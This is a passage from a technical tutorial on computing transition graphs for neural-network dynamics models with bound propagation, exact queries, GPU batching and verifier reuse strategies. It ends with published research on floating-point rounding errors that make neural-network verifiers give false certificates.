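- The second step leads to (0.9, 0.8), which goes to (4.1, 3.2), inside the target.

A search that starts at (−0.5, 0) never moves, because both neurons are off there and the gradient is zero. Li and colleagues therefore run the search from a large batch of starting points. Even so, a failed search does not establish whether the transition is possible.

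Sampling is only worthwhile if it takes less time than the queries it replaces. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* compares ways to find which of three actions a small controller could choose in each of 341,523 cells. Drawing 100 random samples per cell took 173 seconds on one processor. Reluplex took 57,360 seconds, so sampling first would have saved time even if it had replaced only a small share of the Reluplex queries. But ReluVal, a verifier that repeatedly tightens interval-based bounds, gave complete answers in only 73 seconds, so sampling before running it would have lost time.

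### Querying several targets at once

After sampling, the undecided candidates in the example are the five cells centred on f1 = 6. The grouped query y1 ≥ 5 rules out all five, as the three-leaf proof showed. Confirming the reachable cells first helps because a query on a group that contains one of them always returns yes.

If the answer for a group is yes, the witness confirms one cell. We can then divide the remaining cells into smaller groups and query those. If the verifier always reaches an answer, this never takes more queries than testing the cells one by one, because every answer settles at least one cell. However, a grouped query may take longer than a pair query, and a timeout leaves the whole group undecided.

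The same strategy works for image classifiers. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes Calzone, a tool for proving that changes to a few pixels can't alter a classifier's answer. To avoid checking every small set of pixels separately, Calzone checks larger sets that each cover many small ones, and turns to smaller sets when a proof fails. Unlike a transition query, which groups outputs, Calzone groups inputs.

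### Reusing work between queries

A tool can compute the bounds on the neurons' inputs once for each source cell and reuse them for every target. This is why, in Sosnin and Tsay's experiments, exact neuron bounds save time overall after a few queries, even though they are slow to compute. Li and colleagues also reuse the intermediate bounds from an inconclusive first pass to initialize branch and bound.

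A tool that splits the source cell can also reuse the enclosures it computes for the pieces. In the example, if it stores an enclosure for each of the four boxes used to prove f1 < 5, it can test any other target against all four without analyzing the network again.

Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflicts, which are combinations of on and off neurons that the verifier has proved impossible for a query. Suppose we ask whether the example's source cell can reach y1 ≥ 3. If both neurons are off, f1 is 0.5, so "both off" is a conflict. They prove that a conflict stays valid when the input set, the output set or both shrink. This conflict therefore also holds for each of the five target cells centred on f1 = 4, and for any part of the source cell. Their tool passes the stored conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that reasons about true-or-false variables. When the verifier assumes that the first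 neuron is off, the SAT solver deduces that the second must be on, and the verifier skips the case where both are off.

They added this to Marabou and tested it on 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system with four state variables. Whenever a query timed out, they halved the input box along its longest side and passed the conflicts to both halves. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. The gain was smaller for finding the largest harmless change to an image, where the average fell from 316 to 234 seconds. Passing conflicts from a group of targets to its members is sound, but it is untested because both tests changed only the inputs.

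Conflicts don't generally carry over between neighbouring source cells, because neither cell contains the other, but useful splits can. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, save the search tree from one proof and start the next proof from its leaves. This is sound because the leaves together cover every case and the verifier bounds each of them again. Starting from the leaves of the three-leaf proof would take three bound computations instead of five, if the same splits are enough.

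Their tool, IVAN, does this when the network changes, for example after fine-tuning, and also removes splits that helped little the first time. Its geometric mean speedup over the baseline was 3.8x on ACAS Xu networks, so it could save time when someone retrains a dynamics model. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reuses leaves between similar queries on the same network, which is closer to moving from one source cell to the next.

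A proof can also stop early when an earlier proof covers the rest. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, store templates, which are boxes of neuron values at an intermediate layer for which the remaining layers are proven to give a correct answer. If the values for a new query fall inside a template, the proof is finished. This made verification of image classifiers 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast.

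Templates can save only a limited amount of time in small networks. If a fraction ρ of the queries match a template after layer k of L layers that each take the same time, templates save at most ρ(L − k)/L of the total time. With four layers, a template after the first and a match rate of one half, that is 37.5%, before subtracting the time spent building and comparing templates. Das and colleagues found that a fixed template policy made verification up to 14% slower on networks where few queries matched. A template has to treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any query the template covers. When the unstable neurons differ a lot between queries, the template becomes too loose to prove anything. FastCert, the tool by Das and colleagues, tries templates on 200 sample queries per image and does without them if too few match.

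Templates seem less promising for transition graphs. Fischer and colleagues suggest that templates work partly because a classifier maps similar images to similar neuron values. A dynamics model, however, has to keep different states apart to predict where each one goes. A template also serves only one property. "The next state is on the grid" applies to every source cell, but "the next state is not in target cell T" needs a proof only for the few source cells that have T as a candidate.

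### How much time the combination saves

Suppose a grid has 100,000 cells and each one behaves like the source cell in the example. Suppose also that every exact query, grouped or not, takes 0.1 seconds, and that one processor core runs the queries one after another.

| Exact queries | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of cells | 10 billion | 32 years |
| Every candidate left by the bounds (14 per cell) | 1.4 million | 39 hours |
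| Every candidate left after sampling (5 per cell) | 500,000 | 14 hours |
| One grouped query per cell | 100,000 | 2.8 hours |

The other steps add little time. If computing one enclosure takes a millisecond, computing all 100,000 takes 100 seconds. Sampling 100 states per cell takes another 50 seconds at the speed in the controller study, about 5 microseconds per state, and saves 25 hours of exact queries.

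The 0.1 seconds is only a round number. In the controller study, Reluplex averaged about 0.06 seconds per query on a network with five layers of 30 neurons, and ReluVal averaged less than 0.0001 seconds. Deeper networks and larger cells can take far longer. These averages can also understate the time per query, because the bounds have already decided the easy pairs and the remaining ones lie close to the successor set.

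A few hard queries can take up most of the total running time. If 1% of the 500,000 pair queries ran until a 60-second limit, they would take 83 hours. With a one-second limit they would take 1.4 hours, and the graph would keep at most 5,000 more transitions than necessary, as long as the other queries finish within a second. It therefore makes sense to start with a short limit and raise it only for transitions that turn out to matter.

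### Which transitions are worth a query

Many spurious transitions do not affect the property we want to prove. Suppose we want to prove that the model never reaches an unsafe cell. Before running any exact queries, we can search the graph with all undecided transitions included. If the search finds no path from a starting cell to an unsafe cell, the model is safe and the exact queries are unnecessary.

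If the search does find a path to an unsafe cell, we can search again using only the confirmed transitions. If there is still a path, exact queries can't complete the proof on this grid, because they can remove only undecided transitions. But the path doesn't prove that the model is unsafe, because there may be no trajectory that follows it.

In the remaining case, every path to an unsafe cell contains at least one undecided transition. We pick a path and query an undecided transition on it. If the answer is "no", the path is broken, while a "yes" confirms the transition. Repeating the two searches after each answer eventually gives a proof, a path made entirely of confirmed transitions, or a path whose only undecided transitions have timed out. Model checkers use the same principle, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, to decide where an abstraction needs more detail.

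Querying only the undecided transitions that could affect the property can avoid most of the exact queries. An undecided transition matters only if its source cell is reachable from a starting cell and its target cell leads to an unsafe one. For example, if the property is that the model never leaves the grid, a spurious transition between two cells that lead only to other cells on the grid is harmless.

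### Exact queries or smaller cells

The time spent on exact queries could instead go into a finer grid. Smaller cells tighten the bounds and also separate states that behave differently, which exact queries can't do. No query can remove the loop from the example's source cell to itself, because that transition is real. But f1 is at least x1 + 0.5 for every state in the cell, so if we cut the cell into five strips, each 0.4 wide in x1, no strip can be its own successor. Linear bounds with optimized slopes are enough to prove this.

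*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* divides any cell that appears among its own successors into smaller cells, because such a loop prevents a proof that the car reaches its goal. This produced very small cells where the car moves slowly and left most of the grid uniform. The paper warns that the number of cells can explode in higher dimensions.

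A finer grid doesn't necessarily reduce the number of successors per cell. With squares of side 0.5, the square with x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [0, 0.5] has 16 successors, because the model stretches it by a factor of four in each direction. But those 16 squares have a total area of 4, while the nine successors of the original cell have a total area of 36, so the finer graph narrows down the model's next state much more. Exact queries on the original grid can't give this precision, because all nine transitions are real.

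The more state coordinates there are, the less a finer grid can achieve in a given time. In the cost model, the grouped queries take 10,000 seconds. At a millisecond per enclosure, the same time would bound 10 million cells, 100 times as many as before. This makes each cell a tenth as wide in two dimensions but only a little less than half as wide in six, and in both cases the graph has 100 times as many vertices to store and search. Exact queries add no vertices, so they become more attractive as the number of coordinates grows, provided that the undecided transitions are spurious.

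Mathiesen and colleagues combine exact queries with box splitting to certify that a network stays within ε of known dynamics. For each box, they replace the known dynamics with a linear function plus an error interval. If that interval is wider than ε, they split the box without calling the solver. Otherwise, they run Marabou 2.0 and check any counterexample on the true dynamics. If the counterexample doesn't hold there, they split the box. Several processes take boxes from a shared stack, so the work concentrates on the regions where the linear approximation is poor.

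A similar rule based on the neuron bounds could work for transition graphs. A source cell with no unstable neurons needs no branch and bound, because the linear program described earlier is exact there. If we divide the example's source cell into 100 × 100 squares, only the 200 squares on its diagonals could need a complete verifier.

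## Processing thousands of cells together on a GPU

A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of arithmetic units that can apply the same operation to different numbers at the same time. Linear bound propagation suits this hardware because every source cell goes through the same layers with the same weights, so one pass can bound thousands of cells. Exact queries are harder to run together because each search takes different steps, but a branch-and-bound verifier can still use a GPU fully if it processes pieces of many source cells at once.

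### The batch as an extra dimension

To bound N cells together, a tool stores their corners in two arrays with N rows, one for the lower corners and one for the upper. Every later array gets the same extra dimension. (Programmers call arrays with any number of dimensions tensors.) The following table puts two cells of the two-neuron example in one batch and bounds f1 from above:

| Step | Cell [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] | Cell [0.5, 1] × [0, 0.5] |
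|---|---|---|
| Range of z1 | [−2, 2] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| Range of z2 | [−2, 2] | [0, 1] |
| Upper line for both neurons | 0.5·z + 1 | z |
| Bound on f1 in terms of z1 and z2 | z1 + z2 + 4.5 | 2·z1 + 2·z2 + 0.5 |
| Bound on f1 in terms of x1 and x2 | 2·x1 + 4.5 | 4·x1 + 0.5 |
| Maximum over the cell | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Both neurons are unstable in the first cell and stable in the second, but the program performs the same steps for both cells. The signs of l and u determine the slope of the upper line, and the program can select this slope for every neuron of a layer in every cell with a few array operations.

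For a model with five state coordinates and hidden layers of 100 neurons, the calculation goes through these arrays:

1. Two N × 5 arrays hold the lower and upper corners of the cells.
2. Interval arithmetic on the first layer gives two N × 100 arrays with the ranges of its neurons' inputs. The slopes and constants of the lines have the same shape.
3. For each later hidden layer, the tool starts a backward pass with one row of coefficients per neuron, in an N × 100 × 100 array. Each step multiplies the array by the slopes of the lines and then by a weight matrix. At the input, the array has shrunk to N × 100 × 5, and inserting the corners gives the layer's N × 100 bounds.
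4. The last backward pass has one row per output, so its array is N × 5 × 100 and ends as N × 5 × 5. Inserting the corners gives two N × 5 arrays, the lower and upper bounds on the next state.

The formula that converts bounds into interval numbers also works on whole arrays, so the candidate successors of all N cells follow directly.

If the model takes an action as input, each combination of cell and action can be a row of the batch. Shen and Chou's robot planner similarly bounds the outcomes of many candidate action sequences in parallel. In the models of Adams and colleagues, each action has its own network, so a tool would need a separate batch for each network.

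### Memory and arithmetic for 10,000 cells

Suppose the model has five hidden layers of 100 neurons and the batch contains 10,000 cells. With 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each, the arrays have these sizes:

| Array | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, shared by all cells | about 41,000 | 0.16 MB |
| Cell corners | 2 × 10,000 × 5 | 0.4 MB |
| Bounds on the inputs of all hidden neurons | 2 × 10,000 × 500 | 40 MB |
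| One coefficient array for the five outputs | 10,000 × 5 × 100 | 20 MB |
| One coefficient array for a hidden layer's bounds | 10,000 × 100 × 100 | 400 MB |

The memory needed to compute bounds on hidden neurons therefore determines how many cells fit in a batch. The tool needs one coefficient array for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds, and it keeps both the old and new versions in memory while multiplying them by a weight matrix. These four arrays take about 1.6 GB, or 160 KB per cell. At that rate, a GPU with 6 GB of memory could hold at most 37,500 cells and one with 80 GB at most 500,000, though temporary copies reduce both numbers.

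The hidden layers also account for most of the arithmetic. The backward passes for the second to fifth hidden layers require 0, 1, 2 and 3 products of two 100 × 100 matrices, respectively, and each pass ends with a smaller product with the first layer's weights. Computing both lower and upper bounds for these layers takes 12.4 million multiplications per cell and about as many additions, or roughly 250 billion operations for the batch. The final pass for the five outputs adds 8 billion.

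If a GPU sustains roughly 10 trillion operations per second, all of this takes about 26 milliseconds. Moving the coefficient arrays between the GPU's memory and its arithmetic units takes about another 26 milliseconds, since the passes read and write about 26 GB and a fast GPU moves about a terabyte per second. Real programs are slower than such estimates, but even if they took ten times as long, a million cells would take less than a minute, compared with 17 minutes at the one millisecond per cell assumed in the previous section.

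### Fitting more cells into memory

A grid that is too large for one batch can go through the GPU in chunks. The cells do not affect one another's bounds, so chunks of 10,000 give the same result as one batch of a million, apart from rounding. The tool can also split the work within each cell by bounding only some of a layer's neurons at a time. If it bounds 25 of 100 neurons at a time, the coefficient arrays take a quarter of the memory.

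Another option is to bound the hidden neurons in every layer with interval arithmetic. This removes the 400 MB arrays and reduces the total arithmetic by a factor of about 30, but it loosens the bounds on the next state. A compromise is to compute the hidden neurons' bounds once for a block of neighbouring cells, for example two in each of five dimensions, and use them for all 32 cells in the block. This is sound because a bound that holds on the block also holds on every cell in it. Each cell then needs only its own final pass. The lines are as loose as for a cell twice as wide, but the tool still evaluates the resulting linear functions over the smaller cell.

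A tool can also skip neurons that don't need better bounds. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a C++ program that computes interval bounds first, then runs backward passes only for the neurons that these bounds leave unstable. Luna also skips the first layer, where interval arithmetic is exact.

Computing rows only for the unstable neurons saves less in a batch than it does for a single cell. If each cell has 20 unstable neurons in a layer of 100, one cell needs 20 rows instead of 100, but 10,000 cells may have different unstable neurons that together cover the whole layer. To keep the saving, the tool has to give each cell its own list of rows and pad the shorter lists to the length of the longest. The coefficient array then shrinks from 400 MB to 80 MB. A single cell with 90 unstable neurons would increase it to 360 MB, so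 it helps to sort the cells by their number of unstable neurons before forming batches.

Optimizing the lower slopes, as α-CROWN does, takes more memory and computation than plain CROWN. Plain CROWN can discard each coefficient array once it has computed the next, but gradient steps reuse many of the earlier arrays. Luna also optimizes the lower and upper output bounds separately and repeats the full CROWN analysis at each step, so 20 steps for each, as in LeCates and Wu's experiments, require about 40 analyses instead of one. For a large grid, it therefore makes sense to run plain CROWN first and optimize slopes only for cells where tighter bounds could remove a transition that matters.

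### Small jobs leave most of a GPU idle

Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, shows roughly how much a GPU gains from larger batches. They wrote it in JAX, a Python library that compiles array programs for GPUs and works best when array sizes are known in advance. Many reachability tools use Taylor models, which are polynomials with error intervals, but the number of terms in these models varies. Shen and Chou restrict them to a fixed form, such as the linear function plus error interval described earlier, so that every set in a batch has arrays of the same size.

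On an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, they followed a simulated arm with 10 joints and 40 state coordinates for 100 time steps. They then divided the initial set into smaller boxes and processed those in parallel:

| Boxes | Running time | Time per box | Horizontal width of the bounds on the arm's tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 s | 53 ms | 0.84 |
| 64 | 0.119 s | 1.9 ms | 0.81 |
| 512 | 0.385 s | 0.75 ms | 0.74 |

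Processing 64 boxes together took only slightly more than twice as long as processing one, so a single box must have left most of the GPU idle. Processing 512 boxes, eight times as many, took 3.2 times as long as processing 64. The gain from adding boxes shrinks as the GPU fills up.

In a second result from the same work, DiffReach bounded a dynamics model with three hidden layers of 96 neurons over ten time steps, from 128 random initial boxes, about 100 times as fast as a CROWN baseline that could also use the GPU. Part of this speedup comes from bounding each step separately rather than from batching. The baseline bounds all ten steps jointly, as if they were one network with 30 hidden layers, which gives slightly tighter bounds. Because the work grows with the square of the depth, bounding each step separately reduces the arithmetic by a factor of about ten, even without any difference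 in hardware use. A transition graph needs only one step per cell, so it would not get this part of the speedup.

For a single small network, a GPU can even be slower. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the Python library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN. They ran both tools on 11 sets of competition benchmarks, one query at a time, first on a machine with 40 processor cores and then on one with an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 40 cores. The table gives average seconds per query for three of the sets:

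| Networks | Luna, CPU | Luna, GPU | auto_LiRPA, CPU | auto_LiRPA, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | 1.41 | 3.94 | 6.19 | 13.06 |
| Certificates for control systems, 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | 1.23 | 3.79 | 6.77 | 13.08 |
| Image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 44.88 | 13.32 | 136.59 | 25.37 |

Dynamics models on a grid are closer in size to the first two rows, where both tools took two to three times as long on the GPU machine. For the image classifiers, the speedup on the GPU machine was larger than the table shows, because the CPU averages leave out the queries that either tool failed to finish in 300 seconds, including all those on the larger networks, while the GPU averages cover every query. Luna was faster than auto_LiRPA on average in all 11 sets, on both machines. On the CPU machine, its bounds were tighter on average in five sets, equal in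 four and slightly looser in two.

On small networks, much of the running time is start-up. LeCates and Wu measured about 0.5 seconds for Luna and 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA on two tiny test networks. A script that restarted the program for each of 10,000 cells would therefore spend about an hour and a half on start-up with Luna and more than 13 hours with auto_LiRPA. A script that loads the network once and bounds the cells in batches has to start up only once.

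### Why MILP and SMT searches stay on processor cores

A GPU's arithmetic units work in groups, and all units in a group carry out the same instruction. MILP and SMT searches for different queries soon need different instructions. One query may end after its first linear program, while another splits on a neuron, runs into a contradiction, stores it and goes back several steps. Their search trees and stored conflicts also differ in size, so they don't fit into arrays with one row per query. Li and colleagues, who work on α,β-CROWN, say that SMT and MILP methods scale poorly partly because they make limited use of GPUs and parallel computation.

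The queries are independent, however, so they can run in parallel on ordinary processor cores, one per core. When a core finishes, it takes the next query from a list. In the cost model from the previous section, 500,000 pair queries at 0.1 seconds each took 14 hours on one core. On 40 cores they would take about 21 minutes, and the 100,000 grouped queries about four minutes, if sharing memory did not slow the cores down. While a hard query runs to its time limit on one core, the other cores can continue processing queries.

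### Filling the GPU during branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier based on linear bounds can use a GPU because each subproblem requires bounding the same network over a different box. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN does this when splitting the input. It keeps undecided boxes on a stack, takes up to B at a time and bounds them together. It then splits each box that is still undecided in two and puts both halves back on the stack. Li and colleagues report that a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes simultaneously. Neuron splits can also be batched, using an extra array to record which neurons are fixed as on or off in each subproblem.

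A query, however, starts with only one box. Even if every box needs a cut, the number of boxes doubles each round, so it takes 14 rounds of cuts to exceed 10,000. Easy queries end long before that. In the input-splitting proof that f1 stays below 5 in the two-neuron example, the four rounds contain one, two, two and two boxes. If the verifier processed 10,000 such source cells one after another, it would run 40,000 batches of one or two boxes, 70,000 boxes in total. If it pooled the boxes from all the source cells, they would fit into seven batches of 10,000.

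Starting 10,000 queries together is not enough, because a few hard cells can delay the rest. Suppose a grid has a million cells and, as in the example, all but ten cells in each group of 10,000 finish after four rounds. The ten hard cells take 40 rounds, with two boxes each per round after the fourth. If the verifier finishes one group before it starts the next, each group takes seven full batches followed by 36 batches of only 20 boxes, so the whole grid takes 700 full batches and 3,600 nearly empty ones. A small batch takes less time than a full one, but not in proportion to its size. In Shen and Chou's arm experiment, a batch of one box took 45% as long as a batch of 64.

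### A shared queue for many source cells

The remedy is to add new source cells as soon as there is room in the batch. In this example, the boxes from the hard cells would then travel in batches with boxes from other cells, and the whole grid would take about 707 full batches plus at most a few dozen small ones at the end. For transition graphs, such a queue could work as follows:

1. Put every source cell that has undecided targets in the queue. Label each box with its source cell and the targets it might still reach.
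2. Take the next B boxes, whichever source cells they belong to, and bound the next state over each one.
3. Remove from each box's list the targets that its bounds rule out. Run the network on a few states in each box and confirm any transition for which this finds a witness.
4. If a box still has undecided targets, cut it in two and return both halves to the queue with the shortened list.
5. Delete a transition once no box from its source cell lists the target any more and no state has confirmed it.
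6. If a source cell exceeds a limit on its number of boxes, take its boxes out of the queue and keep its undecided transitions.

The targets differ from box to box, but this affects only the comparison in step 3. The pass through the network, which takes most of the computation, is the same for all boxes.

Without the limit in step 6, a successor set that touches the face of a target cell could produce new boxes forever. On a stack, where the newest boxes come out first, the boxes from a few such cells could multiply until they filled every batch. A first-in, first-out queue reaches the boxes from every cell but leaves more boxes waiting. A box in five dimensions takes only about 50 bytes with its labels. If the tool also stores the bounds on all 500 neurons, to save time when it processes the box's halves, each box takes another 4 KB, and a million waiting boxes need 4 GB.

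α,β-CROWN's interface, as Li and colleagues present it, doesn't include such a queue. A call starts from a single input box and returns one status: verified, falsified or unknown. If the property joins several conditions with "and", their subproblems share the stack, so one call could ask whether a source cell misses each of several targets. But the call ends at the first counterexample, and therefore as soon as it finds that one of the targets is reachable. Luna's published examples also set one input box per call. To get separate answers for many source cells, one would have to write the queue oneself and use a library such as auto_LiRPA for the batches of bounds.

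### Three million regions on a 6 GB card

The closest published example, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen et al., 2025), pools regions from a whole state space to check a single property. It verifies neural networks that serve as barrier functions. A barrier function assigns a number to every state, and a valid one proves that a controller can keep the system in the set of states where that number is zero or more. Verification must show that this set contains no unsafe state and that, at every state in it, some control input keeps the function from decreasing faster than allowed.

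Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. They first compute linear bounds on the function's value. Only regions where the value might be zero or more go into batches for the second condition, which also requires bounds on the function's gradient. If the bounds don't show whether the condition holds, the method splits the region across its longest edge and checks both parts. Most splits occur where the function or the condition is close to zero.

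They ran the experiments on a GTX 1060, a consumer GPU from 2016 with 6 GB of memory, and proved all six functions valid:

| Neurons in the hidden layers | Regions examined | Time | Regions per second | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 860 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 610 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | 1,000 | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | 63 | timeout |
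| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | 790 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | 1,400 | not applicable |

The largest run processed three million regions in 36 minutes and had the highest rate. The network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons has 16 times as many weights between its hidden layers as the networks with two layers of 64, and its rate was 10 to 22 times lower. Computing gradient bounds adds work that an enclosure query doesn't require, so the bounds for a transition graph should take less time per region on the same card.

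The last column gives the time that dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions, took on the same networks. On the two functions that both methods verified, the batched method was more than 300 times as fast as dReal. The methods differ in both algorithm and hardware, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the GPU and how much from the linear bounds.

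## Rounding errors and solver tolerances

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating point, with about 7 significant digits in 32 bits or 16 in 64 bits, and round the result of almost every operation. The verifier rounds its calculations, so its answer may be wrong even for the exact function f. The deployed model also rounds, so it computes a slightly different function, for which a correct proof about f may not hold. The transition graph stays sound if these errors only add transitions, but they can also remove a real one and make it unsound.

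### How rounding loses a transition

Suppose a tool keeps three significant digits and computes an upper bound by adding 0.004 to 1.00 three times. The exact sum is 1.012, but each addition gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. If a target cell starts at 1.01, the tool deletes it, although the model may be able to reach it. Adding the three small numbers first gives 0.012 and then 1.012, which rounds to 1.01. The computed bound depends on the order of the additions, which numerical libraries often choose for speed.

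In 32-bit arithmetic, one operation has a relative rounding error of at most 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8. For a sum of n products, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses an error bound of about n × 2^-24 times the sum of the products' absolute values, which holds for any order of addition. If a neuron has 100 inputs and the absolute values of its products add up to 10, the error is at most about 6 × 10^-5 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^-13 in 64-bit arithmetic.

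Suppose that bounds on five coordinates are too tight by 6 × 10^-5 and the grid cells are 2 wide. If the bounds fall at random places relative to the grid lines, each one has a 0.003% chance of being on the wrong side of a line. With ten bounds per source cell, about 300 cells in a million would lose candidate successors, some of which could be real.

Converting a bound to an interval number can also omit a cell. With intervals of width 0.1 starting at 0, an upper bound of 0.3 touches interval 3. But neither 0.3 nor 0.1 has an exact binary form, so in 64-bit arithmetic 0.3/0.1 gives 2.9999999999999996, which rounds down to 2. Widths such as 1/8 avoid this problem, as does adding the neighbouring interval whenever the quotient is very close to a whole number.

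### Rounding outward

A tool can keep its bounds valid by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the three-digit example, the upper bound then grows to 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, which is safe but looser than necessary. DeepPoly accounts for rounding in this way (Jia and Rinard, 2020, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*). PyRAT does too, but only on CPUs, and users can turn it off for speed (Lemesle and colleagues). PyTorch, which PyRAT uses on GPUs, cannot control the rounding direction, according to Tsao and Talbot in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*.

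GPUPoly, the tool in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), rounds outward on a GPU. It replaces each coefficient of the linear bounds with an interval. This doubles the memory, more than doubles the number of operations and prevents the use of standard matrix libraries. For the batch of 10,000 cells in the previous section, the coefficient arrays would take 3.2 GB instead of 1.6 GB. GPUPoly also widens every sum to cover rounding in the deployed model.

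These small widenings can add up. GPUPoly as shipped certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers that Murray tested in 32-bit arithmetic. Small dynamics models should suffer less because their sums are shorter. Using 64 bits also makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN can run in either precision. But without outward rounding or a proven error bound, 64-bit arithmetic makes a wrong answer less likely without ruling it out.

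### Tolerances and large constants

MILP solvers usually work in floating point and allow small violations. A feasibility tolerance lets a solution violate a constraint slightly, and an integrality tolerance lets a nearly integer value count as an integer.

Large constants magnify the errors that these tolerances allow. In the MILP encoding of a ReLU, the constraint h ≤ u·s should force the output h to 0 when s = 0. If the solver accepts s = 0.00001 as 0, h can be as large as 0.00001·u. In the two-neuron example, u = 2 limits the error in f1 to less than 0.0001. With the valid but very loose bound u = 1,000,000 and an equally loose lower bound, each neuron could output 10 while off, and f1 could appear to reach 40.5 instead of 4.5. Tight neuron bounds therefore make the answers more reliable and faster to compute.

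A solver's tolerance can add false transitions by letting it accept states just outside a cell. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Reluplex reported three extra actions because of such states, and a smaller tolerance removed them. A tool can also catch these errors by moving the reported witness to the nearest point of the source cell and running the network there. If the new state doesn't reach the target, the transition is still undecided, because another state in the cell might reach it.

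Large constants can also make a solver wrongly report that linear constraints have no solution. To prove that there is no solution, a solver multiplies the constraints by suitable numbers and adds them to get a contradiction. For the target cell centred on (2, 4), the constraints y1 ≤ 3 and y2 ≥ 3 give y1 − y2 ≤ 0. The network's equations give y1 − y2 = 4·h2 + 0.5, so 4·h2 + 0.5 ≤ 0. Adding 4 times the constraint −h2 ≤ 0 gives 0.5 ≤ 0, which is impossible.

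Suppose rounding turns the multiplier 4 into 4.0000001. The remaining inequality is 0.5 − 0.0000001·h2 ≤ 0, which is still impossible because h2 is at most 2. If the only upper bound on h2 were 10 million, the left side could be as low as −0.5, and there would be no contradiction. A solver that drops the tiny leftover coefficient would still report that no solution exists. That happens to be true here, but in another problem dropping the coefficient could delete a real transition.

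### Networks that make a verifier wrong

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network that makes a MILP-based verifier wrongly report that no counterexample exists. For inputs between 0 and 0.5, one neuron adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is at least 2^54. The exact sum is 1, but in 64-bit arithmetic ω + 1 rounds to ω, so subtracting ω afterwards gives 0. The deployed network adds the 1 last and correctly gets 1, but users can't control the order of addition inside a MILP solver.

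In tests with 8,500 parameter settings, MIPVerify, the tool from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, never detected that the network changes its answer within the input range, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as its solver. If this neuron's output were a coordinate of the next state, the same error would omit a transition that points in half of the source cell make.

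The large weights are easy to notice, but spreading ω over 20 or 50 layers hid them, and the attack still succeeded in nearly all cases. As a defence, Zombori and colleagues change every weight by a small random relative amount, for example up to 10^-9. The two large weights then no longer cancel, and the neuron either stays off permanently or produces a large output that the verifier detects. The change barely affects an ordinary network, but the resulting proof applies to the changed network, and the defence targets only this attack.

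Jia and Rinard showed that MIPVerify can also be wrong about networks trained in the usual way. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter its classification. They then searched for a small change that altered the deployed network's classification, and found one in 82 of 320 combinations of image and software implementation. The equivalent case on a grid is a successor set that ends just short of a target cell, which is likely to happen somewhere among millions of pairs of cells.

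CROWN could not certify any of the darkened MNIST images, so its looser bounds protected it from this attack. To get a false certificate from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to construct a network. They exploited the difference in rounding between running layers one by one and merging them, as a verifier does when their neurons are always on.

### Newer attacks and tests

Murray tested whether loose bounds are generally enough to protect against rounding errors. The certifier was formally verified and computed in exact fractions, so only the deployed network rounded. On three normally trained image classifiers, a search found no wrong certificates for test images at the usual perturbation sizes, but it found some for specially constructed inputs at perturbations between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6.

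Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one network and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. Near a million, however, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.06 apart, so rounding removes much of the original signal. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. The same change to the other two networks produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

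A dynamics model could have this problem without an attacker, for example if it represents position in metres from a distant origin. Near five million metres, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point values are half a metre apart.

In 2026, Tsao and Talbot ran several verifiers on nine competition problems, each involving a network with one hidden layer, and turned off counterexample search in the tools that had it. α,β-CROWN wrongly reported that two of the problems had no counterexample, though for one of them it made this error only on a CPU. PyRAT was wrong on the same two problems when run on a GPU. With outward rounding on a CPU, PyRAT made no errors but finished only one problem within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot's own GPU solver, JET, also rounds outward and made no errors, but it solved only two problems.

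Tsao and Talbot blame rounding for the wrong answers, although their experiment doesn't rule out other software errors. With its usual attacks and a MILP solver, α,β-CROWN had answered every problem in this benchmark correctly at the competition. This is another reason to sample before running exact queries on a transition graph. A transition with a checked witness should stay in the graph even if a verifier later answers "no", which would mean that the verifier is faulty.

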